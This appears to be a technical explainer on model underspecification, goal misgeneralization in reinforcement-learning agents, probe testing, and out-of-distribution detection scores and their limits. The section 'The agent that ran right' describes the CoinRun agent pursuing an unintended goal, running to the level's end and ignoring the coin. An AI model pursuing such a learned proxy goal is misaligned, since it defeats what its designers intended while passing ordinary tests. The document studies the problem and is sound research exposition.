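The evidence for underspecification is the spread in accuracy between copies, which is more than 20 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. The fall in average accuracy shows only that corrupted pictures are harder. A copy's score on ordinary pictures also barely predicted its score on any of the corrupted sets. The spread also grew on inputs that a component could easily receive in use. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

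D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a fault that every copy learns from the training data. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks predicted the label in the training data, so retraining with a new seed would probably produce the same fault. Comparing copies would not reveal it, but a test image such as a harmless mole with ink around it might.

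Newer experiments show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognizer to 460 hours of recorded English six times, changing only the seed. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. An engineer who chose the copy with the best held-out score would have picked the one that did worst on Common Voice. With a language model four times as large and three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 points on the held-out recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

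Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reported an even clearer split in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every such example in the training data. One moves the main verb's auxiliary, as English grammar requires, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules disagree on "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", where the second rule would begin the question with "Doesn't". On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it always follows the grammatical rule and 0% if it always follows the word-order rule.

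Zhao and colleagues trained 80 copies of each version of the model. In one version, the model had six layers, and 90% of the sentences meant to encourage one rule or the other favoured grammar. Most copies of this version scored 100% and some scored 0%. These copies could not have been distinguished by testing them on more questions like those in training. Copies with three layers clustered around 70%, so they did not follow either rule consistently.

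### The agent that ran right

A component that chooses actions can have the same ambiguity in what it pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. They trained an agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take, on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. It would therefore have earned the same reward whether it sought the coin or just ran right.

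The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This ruled out "get the coin" as a description of what it had learned, but left both "run right" and "go to the end wall". To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, which fits the test with the moved coin but not the one with the permeable wall.

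How likely this fault is depends on the training data. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better with moved coins when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. Variety had a similar effect in language models trained on tasks where particular symbols always played the same role. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that models trained this way on a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed when the researchers reversed the roles, while those trained on a larger one succeeded.

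An unfamiliar input may reveal nothing about such a fault. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The paper calls a maze distinguishing if some ideal way of heading for the corner is not an ideal way of getting the cheese. If the tester paints the walls a new colour but leaves the cheese in the corner, the maze is unfamiliar but not distinguishing, and a mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese will pass.

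They also prove that training on too few distinguishing mazes can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose the average reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may well return that mouse. Newer training methods search for mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that these methods made the fault less common but did not eliminate it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the extreme case, in which two objectives call for exactly the same behaviour throughout training. Reward from such training cannot favour one objective over the other.

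A difference on unfamiliar inputs isn't always a fault, because the designers may never have decided what the component should do there. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

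Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested choices like this on a larger scale. They trained 108 maze agents, each to reach either one kind of object or two kinds in order, and tested them on all 276 pairings of 24 objects. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although training had not rewarded any choice between objects. The researchers used three quarters of the pairings to give each object a score, similar to a chess rating. In 89.73% of the remaining pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. This supports using probes, because an agent's responses to some unfamiliar inputs carried information about its responses to others. Since training had not rewarded these preferences, the result also shows that orderly behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is not evidence that the designers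 chose it.

### Familiar items and foils

Probe tests can also check whether a component recognizes unfamiliar inputs. When a traffic-sign classifier with an OOD detector gives an ordinary label, the detector has accepted the picture as familiar. If testers use only familiar European signs, a detector that accepts every picture gets a perfect score. Psychologists have the same difficulty when someone claims to have heard of a novelist, because the answer alone does not show whether the person is telling the truth or exaggerating. The solution is to include foils, plausible items that do not exist, because any claim to know one must be false.

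Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, built a questionnaire on this principle. It has 150 items in ten categories, such as historical names, physical sciences and consumer products. Each category contains 12 real items and 3 foils, and people rate their familiarity with every item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well a person or machine can tell a signal from background noise. It sorts responses into four outcomes:

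| | Accepted as familiar | Rejected as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Real item | Hit | Miss |
| Foil | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In this questionnaire, a false alarm is an unfamiliar item that a person accepts, whereas for out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors it is a familiar input that the detector flags.

Two formulas separate knowledge from readiness to claim it. Let $H$ be the hit rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate, and $z$ the function that converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A memory experiment, *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting*, gives them as

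$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right)$$

The first measures how well someone tells real items from foils. The second measures bias, and a negative value means the person tends to accept items. Suppose Anna claims to know 110 of the 120 real items and 20 of the 30 foils, while Ben claims to know 90 real items and 3 foils.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
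|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 92% | 67% | 0.95 | −0.91 |
| Ben | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |

Anna has more hits, so she would look more knowledgeable than Ben if the test had no foils. But Ben is much better at telling real items from foils. If the strength of familiarity follows a bell curve of the same width for real items and foils, these values of $d'$ correspond to an AUROC of 0.75 for Anna and 0.92 for Ben.

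As with abstention, the test needs familiar items, because otherwise a person could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Paulhus and colleagues add that people who know more of the real items often claim more foils too, so the number of foils claimed is a poor measure of exaggeration by itself. In their preliminary study of 44 students, accuracy correlated at 0.48 with IQ test scores, while bias correlated at 0.40 with how highly the students rated their own general knowledge.

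Claiming to know a single foil is also too common to reveal much about a person. In *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, 64% of 168 participants claimed some knowledge of at least one nonexistent mathematical concept. Similarly, the more often sound components fail a probe, the less a single failure reveals about a component.

### How much one response is worth

Suppose 10% of components built a certain way are faulty, and a sound component fails 5% of probes while a faulty one fails 40%. Out of 1,000 such components, 100 are faulty, and 40 of those fail a given probe. Of the 900 sound ones, 45 fail it. So 40 of the 85 components that fail are faulty, and one failure raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 47%. Of the 915 that pass, 60 are faulty, so one pass lowers the chance only to about 7%.

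The same calculation is shorter in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{fail})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{fail})} = \frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{faulty})}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{sound})} = \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.40}{0.05} = \frac{8}{9}$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the strength of the evidence. It is 8 for a failure and 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, for a pass. A pass is weak evidence because the faulty component also passes most probes. For an ordinary test item, the two failure rates are usually much closer together:

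| Test item | Sound component fails | Faulty component fails | Chance of a fault after a failure | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5% | 40% | 47% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary item, fault slightly visible | 1% | 2% | 18% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary item, fault invisible | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |

If the results were independent, six passes in a row on probes would bring the chance of a fault below 1%. Ordinary items would require 237 correct answers in a row if the sound component had an error rate of 1% and the faulty one 2%. An ordinary test can still find that fault, because engineers often have thousands of labelled items. In 10,000 items, the sound component would make about 100 errors and the faulty one about 200. If both error rates were 1%, however, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a million items would leave the chance of a fault at 10%. The grammar models and the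 coin agent come close to this case, since the right and wrong rules agree on the familiar data.

The rates in this example are invented. To estimate real ones, a tester needs components already known to be sound or faulty, and the results can vary widely. For the six-layer models that Zhao and colleagues trained, one well-chosen sentence is almost enough to tell which rule a copy follows, because most copies scored 100% and the others close to 0%. The pixelated pictures are far less informative. A ResNet-50 copy one standard deviation above the average classifies 22.1% of them correctly, compared with 17.3% for a copy one standard deviation below. If a tester is equally likely to have either copy, one correct answer raises the chance that it is the better one from 50% to only 56%. Telling the two apart reliably would take hundreds of pictures.

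A component can also pass many probes by luck. In the follow-up experiment *CoinRun* (2023), a program that chose at random between three rightward moves, ignoring the coin, collected it in 55.50% of levels. A conventionally trained agent collected it in 59.13%, which is little evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek coins. If a sound agent would collect 95% of coins, the evidence from each level is about as strong as in the worked example. A collected coin lowers a 10% chance of a fault to about 6%, and a missed one raises it to about 50%.

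The agent's movements were more informative than its score. The researchers saw it jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it. Testers could learn more from each level by putting the coin only where an agent running right would not bump into it, because a faulty agent would then rarely pass.

### Probes that mislead

Inferring a fault from a failed test assumes that sound components seldom fail that test. This assumption is doubtful when the component will never meet the test input in service. A sound traffic-sign classifier might label random noise as a speed limit because neither its design nor its training covered noise. If sound and faulty classifiers both do this 40% of the time, a failure doesn't help the tester tell which kind they have. Whether the failure matters depends on the operational design domain and on what the car would do with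 the label.

Finding an input that makes one particular component fail is not evidence of a fault if the same search would succeed on every component, sound or faulty. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple type of neural network in which some of the internal numbers are random and stay fixed during training. For any network of this type, they could find a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled its error but hardly affected other networks that scored the same on ordinary inputs. An input found this way may still show engineers something they need to fix. But to use the failure rates in the worked example, a tester has to choose the probes without looking at how this component responds to them.

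Passes can also mislead if the component relies on a trivial cue. Suppose a detector for a traffic-sign classifier flags every picture without colour. It would flag a thousand chest X-rays but accept a colour photograph of a Chinese road sign as familiar. Greyscale pictures of the familiar European signs would expose the shortcut, because the detector would flag those too. Colour photographs of foreign signs, taken with the same camera as the familiar ones, would also expose it, because the detector would accept them. Paulhus and colleagues designed their foils to be plausible members of each category for much the same reason.

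The memory test in *Image memorability depends on interference in memory* uses two kinds of unfamiliar picture and scores them separately. Some are completely new, and others, called lures, resemble pictures the participants have already seen. Someone who remembers only that there was a beach will correctly reject a picture of a kitchen but may accept a different beach. Completely new pictures correspond roughly to far-OOD inputs and lures to near-OOD inputs, and a good score on one kind does not guarantee a good score on the other.

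Some components do their task well but cannot signal that an input is unfamiliar. The plain European classifier fails every probe with an unlisted sign, however well it has learned the listed ones, so the likelihood ratio for those failures is 1. The failures are still strong evidence about the car, which will act on a wrong label unless another part corrects the error. To learn about the classifier, a tester can use altered pictures of listed signs, such as the snowy stop sign. The correct label is then available to the classifier, but it may not choose that label if it has learned the wrong features.

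The calculation for six passes multiplies the likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the results are independent once we know whether the component is sound or faulty. Thirty pictures of one Chinese sign, taken as a car drives towards it, will mostly get the same response. A tester who counted 30 passes on them as independent would calculate that the chance of a fault had fallen from 10% to about one in nine million. If the later pictures add nothing to the first, the correct figure is still about 7%. Counting 30 failures as independent would likewise overstate the evidence for a fault.

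Ginjala and colleagues checked for this problem by resampling speakers, each with all their recordings, instead of individual recordings. This made little difference to the uncertainty in their results because the 8,998 recordings came from 6,048 people. The correction could have been large if there had been 30 recordings from each of 300 people.

Changing the kind of probe avoids repetition, but it can change which fault the test can detect. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation among the 50 ResNet-50 copies between accuracy on one kind of corrupted picture and accuracy on another. A copy that does well on pixelated pictures may therefore do badly on pictures with changed contrast. A tester who wants to know how a component handles low contrast has to use low-contrast pictures as probes.

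## How classifiers recognize unfamiliar inputs and where they fail

Some OOD detectors compute an unfamiliarity score from the classifier's outputs or internal features. Others are separate models that screen inputs before the classifier receives them. A built-in detector can only use what the classifier has learned to distinguish, while a separate one can pick up other differences. If a separate detector rejects a Chinese road sign, the tester learns something about the detector but almost nothing about the classifier.

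### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the highest of the softmax probabilities, known as the maximum softmax probability, and treated low values as a sign of unfamiliarity:

$$s_{conf}(x) = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

A classifier's confidence can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is inaccurate as a probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, far too high as an estimate of its chance of being right. But the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits, so its confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Confidence worked much less well for detecting unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training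 data. A program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on blog posts, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

Confidence also ignores the overall level of the raw scores, so it is the same for the two sets in the earlier softmax example (4, 1, 0 and −6, −9, −10). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, called the energy:

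$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. The two sets of raw scores have energies of −4.07 and 5.93, so a threshold can separate them. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar picture and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

One test of the energy score used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten everyday classes, and six sets of unfamiliar pictures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, energy let through 33% of the unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 51% for confidence. The gain was much smaller in AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Average AUROC was 0.919 for energy and 0.909 for confidence, and energy did worse than confidence on textures and house numbers.

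Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how probable an input is under the training distribution. This argument is weakened by the fact that ordinary training doesn't directly control the energy. It rewards only the right probabilities, and adding the same number to every raw score changes the energy but not the probabilities. Liu and colleagues also retrained the network to give familiar pictures low energy and a large set of unrelated pictures high energy. The retrained network classified only 3% of the unfamiliar test pictures as familiar.

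### Distances between features

Just before the raw scores, a network computes a list of several hundred or more numbers called features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features $f(x)$ lie from those of the training data. For each class $c$, they averaged the features of the training pictures to get a centre $\mu_c$. They then estimated how features vary around the centres, using one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

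$$s_{Maha}(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose familiar pictures have two independent features, centred at (0, 0), with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A picture at (5, 0) gets a score of 25, while a picture at (0, 10) gets a score of 1. The second picture scores lower, despite being twice as far from the centre in ordinary distance, because familiar pictures often vary that much in the second feature.

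Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on a CIFAR-10 network, using house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the network's confidence detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Two refinements together raised the figure to 96%. One slightly alters each picture to bring it closer to its nearest centre, and the other combines scores from several layers of the network.

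### A separate model of the inputs

A generative model assigns a probability density $p(x)$ to every possible picture, regardless of the classifier's labels. Engineers train it on the same pictures as the classifier and reject any input with a low density. The unfamiliarity score is $-\log p(x)$. This seems to measure familiarity directly, and many researchers expected it to work better than the classifier's confidence.

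Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs like its training data. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, whose classes include dogs, horses and trucks, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 pictures needed 3.46 bits and house numbers needed 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. A filter that used this model to reject low-likelihood inputs would reject dogs before house numbers. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, though a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

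Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the house-number pictures varying less. A simpler case shows how high density can be misleading. If you draw 3,072 numbers independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest when every number is 0. But no draw will look like that, because the squares of the numbers in a typical draw add up to about 3,072. A detector that uses density would therefore rate the all-zero list as more familiar than any real draw.

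### Confidence far from the training data

Classifiers have a related problem with inputs far from the training data. For example, a three-class classifier might give raw scores of 8, 1 and 0 for a familiar input and 2, 1 and 0 for an unfamiliar one. If the classifier is linear and has no constant terms, multiplying every number in the unfamiliar input by ten also multiplies its raw scores by ten, to 20, 10 and 0.

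| Input | Raw scores | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | −8.00 |
| Unfamiliar | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | −2.41 |
| Unfamiliar, multiplied by ten | 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | −20.00 |

A detector that flags confidence below 0.9 catches the first unfamiliar input but accepts the second, which is further from the training data. Using an energy score instead doesn't help, because the last input scores as more familiar than the familiar one.

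Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks has this problem. A ReLU network replaces the negative numbers inside it with zero and leaves the positive ones alone. This divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. If we start from an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, we eventually enter a region that we never leave. From then on, the raw score for class $k$ is

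$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The gaps between the highest raw score and the others grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the confidence approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction as long as no two classes have identical weights $v_k$. Dividing all raw scores by a constant, a common way of correcting overconfidence, only delays it.

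Hein and colleagues checked the result by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits. Multiplying pushes some pixels past their maximum brightness, so the resulting images are not valid. When the researchers forced the values back into the valid range, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

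Training the network to be unsure about noise, including noise adjusted to raise its confidence, reduced that share to 3.4%. The median factor rose to 45.3, so the overconfidence began further from the training data but did not disappear, as the theorem predicts. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network, whose score dominates those of the ordinary classes far from the training data. It proves that confidence in the ordinary classes can't become arbitrarily high there. Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly cover transformers, a newer type of network that rescales its features at each layer.

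Image classifiers can be highly confident about meaningless pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random pictures, changed them at random, and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence in some class. Within 50 rounds, this produced pictures that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence, although people could see no digit in them. An ImageNet network was harder to fool with noise, but its median confidence on patterned pictures was 88% across its 1,000 classes.

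Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier divides the whole space of possible pictures into regions, one for each class. A class's region can be far larger than the part that contains real examples, and a picture deep inside the region gets high confidence even if it is nothing like those examples.

They also tried adding a class for fooling pictures and retraining. After 15 rounds, a quarter of the digit classifier's training pictures were fooling pictures, but it was still just as easy to fool. For the ImageNet classifier, retraining lowered the median confidence for new fooling pictures from 88% to 12%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same drawing method into the fooling class. It had largely learned to recognize the drawing method, much like the detector that flags every picture without colour.

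### The case against current detectors

In their 2025 critique, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that such failures come from the whole approach of training a classifier on familiar classes and then using its features or outputs to detect unfamiliar inputs, rather than from flaws in particular formulas. A distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and a confidence score reflects uncertainty about the label, but neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

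Their clearest example is a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which classified 95% of familiar test pictures correctly. When the researchers gave it pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis score distinguished them from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. To tell cats from airplanes and trucks, the network can rely on fur, eyes or legs, which dogs also have. Its training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', so a different formula applied to the same features couldn't reliably separate them either.

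To find out how often this limits detectors in practice, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They did this for four ImageNet networks and three sets of unfamiliar pictures. Engineers can't train a real detector this way because they don't have the unfamiliar pictures in advance. Even with that advantage, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC irreducible error. That term is a little too strong, since a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one misses, but the oracle's AUROC is a reasonable estimate of the best that distance scores can achieve.

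Existing scores also perform worse than the oracle, because features that don't help detect a particular unfamiliar set add noise to the distance. Keeping only the combinations of features that worked best for each set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked for one set made detection worse on the others, so engineers would have to know what unfamiliar inputs to expect before they could choose the right features.

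Confidence scores can be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Scores based on uncertainty separated familiar ImageNet pictures to which several labels could apply from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar pictures. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other collections.

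### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies, including outlier exposure, the method described earlier of training a classifier to be unsure about unrelated pictures. Outlier exposure made the classifier less accurate on altered pictures and did not improve detection of handwritten digits, which differ greatly from natural photographs.

Adding a "none of these" class has a similar limitation. The researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class works when engineers can collect examples similar to what the system will encounter, which is hard to do for a car on public roads.

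Another approach is to train several networks (an ensemble) or estimate a range of plausible weights for one network (a Bayesian neural network). If the resulting networks disagree on an input, the input is probably unfamiliar. But with unlimited familiar training data, only one set of weights would remain plausible, and the disagreement would vanish even on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with airplanes, trucks and dogs, where dogs were unfamiliar, Li and colleagues found that detection became worse as they added familiar training data, approaching the level of a single network.

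In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained ordinary and Bayesian networks on small sets of handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. Both detection scores measured how spread out the class probabilities were.

| Training pictures | Ordinary network, AUROC | Bayesian network, AUROC |
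|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The Bayesian network's advantage fell from about 31 points to 15 as the data increased, which fits Li and colleagues' argument. But the Bayesian network's own AUROC rose, so extra data doesn't always hurt. Part of the advantage may also come from it being a better classifier. With 500 pictures, it labelled 93% of digits correctly, while the ordinary network labelled 84% correctly. On CIFAR-10, where Raina and Schmah started both networks from weights learned on ImageNet, the Bayesian network's advantage was only about one point or less.

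Larger networks learn more features that help with detection, but Li and colleagues found that the improvement was slow on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of new classes. Even the largest model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, had more than 5% irreducible error, and existing scores remained well below the oracle. This criticism is weaker than the others because an AUROC ceiling near 0.95 would still allow a useful detector, but engineers would need a score that comes close to that ceiling without using the unfamiliar images.

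The objection that a classifier has learned only what separates its classes does not apply to separate generative models, but Li and colleagues object to them for another reason. A generative model estimates $p(x)$, the probability of $x$ among familiar inputs, but the chance that an input is unfamiliar also depends on the probability of $x$ among unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. Inputs of 1.5 and −1.5 are equally probable among familiar inputs, so a perfect model of those inputs gives both the same score, even though 1.5 is about 400 times as probable as −1.5 among unfamiliar inputs.

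That perfect model achieves an AUROC of 0.86 in this example. A bad model centred far to the left of the data approaches 0.92 because it treats larger inputs as less familiar. Li and colleagues found something similar with the features of an ImageNet network. They fitted a bell curve to each class, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance, step by step, with one that treats all features alike. Detection improved at every step, even though adjusting for covariance is what distinguishes the Mahalanobis score from ordinary distance.

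### Newer scores and benchmark results

A classifier computes the raw score for a class from only one direction in its feature space. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) improves detection scores by also using the rest of the features. It splits an input's features into the part along the predicted class's direction and the remainder. Remainders for pictures of the same class tend to point in a similar direction, so CORE measures the angle between an input's remainder and the average remainder for the predicted class. It then puts this result and the energy score on the same scale and adds them.

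The comparison covered 17 scores on five combinations of network and training data, with eight sets of unfamiliar pictures for each combination. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the scores. ViT is a transformer for images, ASH zeroes out weak features before computing the raw class scores, and MDS++ is a version of the Mahalanobis score that first scales all feature vectors to the same length.

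| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | All five combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.782 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| MDS++ | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.836 |
| ASH | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.664 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.849 |

A score that works well on one network can be worse than guessing on another. ASH fell to 0.368 on ViT because it assumes that most features are near zero, which is true of many older networks but not of transformers. A score can also fail because it has too few training examples for comparison. One that uses the distance to the nearest training examples got only 0.448 on ViT when Yang, Kim and Bahk gave it 1% of the training pictures, but it reached 0.778 with all of them.

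The gains are also uneven between near-OOD and far-OOD images. For Swin, another transformer trained on ImageNet, CORE raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 0.82 to 0.89 on near-OOD sets and from 0.85 to 0.92 on far-OOD sets. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it raised the far-OOD figure from 0.81 to 0.83 but lowered the near-OOD figure from 0.80 to 0.78. Yang, Kim and Bahk acknowledge that their score weakens when new classes are very similar to familiar ones. This follows from Li and colleagues' argument, because the remainder is part of the features, and if dogs and cats have the same features, they also have the same remainders.

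Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed LogitGap, the average difference between the highest raw score and the others. In the three-class example, LogitGap is 7.5 for the familiar input and 1.5 for the unfamiliar one, but it rises to 15 when the unfamiliar input is multiplied by ten, so like confidence, it fails far from the data. On a CIFAR-10 network, it did slightly better than confidence, scoring 0.889 rather than 0.880 on near-OOD sets and 0.915 rather than 0.907 on far-OOD sets.

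Outlier exposure did far better in the same comparison, averaging 0.950 and 0.964, but its scores differed greatly between datasets. It reached 0.99 on one near-OOD set and 0.91 on the other, and it did slightly worse than plain confidence on handwritten digits. Li and colleagues had also found that it didn't help with digits.

Liang and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, with three difficult sets of new classes. When CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, LogitGap had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for confidence. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, LogitGap also accepted about 75% of unfamiliar ones. With only 100 familiar classes, its AUROC was 0.91 and it accepted 44% of unfamiliar pictures. Detection seems to get harder as the list of familiar classes grows, presumably because more new classes resemble something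 on the list.

These results are evidence against part of the critique, since detectors work considerably better than chance on most of the benchmark sets and better formulas help. But engineers choosing a score still need to test it on their own network, with unfamiliar inputs similar to those they expect.

### What a detector can learn in theory

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar training data, gets close to the best possible detector whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that no algorithm can do this in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

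Suppose half of all inputs in service are unfamiliar, and 10% of familiar inputs fall in a certain region. If no unfamiliar inputs fall there, the detector should accept everything in the region, because rejecting it would add errors on 5% of all inputs. If all the unfamiliar inputs fall there, the detector should reject everything in the region, because rejecting causes errors on 5% of all inputs and accepting causes errors on 50%. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both cases. The algorithm therefore has to treat the region the same way in both, and more training data can't show which way is right.

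An algorithm can sometimes learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they never overlap with familiar ones, though that condition alone is not enough. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough training set will eventually include every familiar input, and the algorithm can then reject everything else. Fang and colleagues show that the algorithm must also be able to choose from essentially every possible detector. The number of possible digital pictures is finite but far too large for any training set to cover, so a practical detector needs assumptions about what unfamiliar pictures look like.

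Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtained a stronger guarantee by changing the goal. Their algorithm doesn't try to decide which inputs are unfamiliar. It tries to avoid wrong labels, and it may abstain. It needs labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may choose. It works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier to the training data.
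2. Search for another classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. Abstain on the inputs where they disagree, and repeat the search until no classifier disagrees on many of the remaining inputs.
4. Label those with the first classifier.

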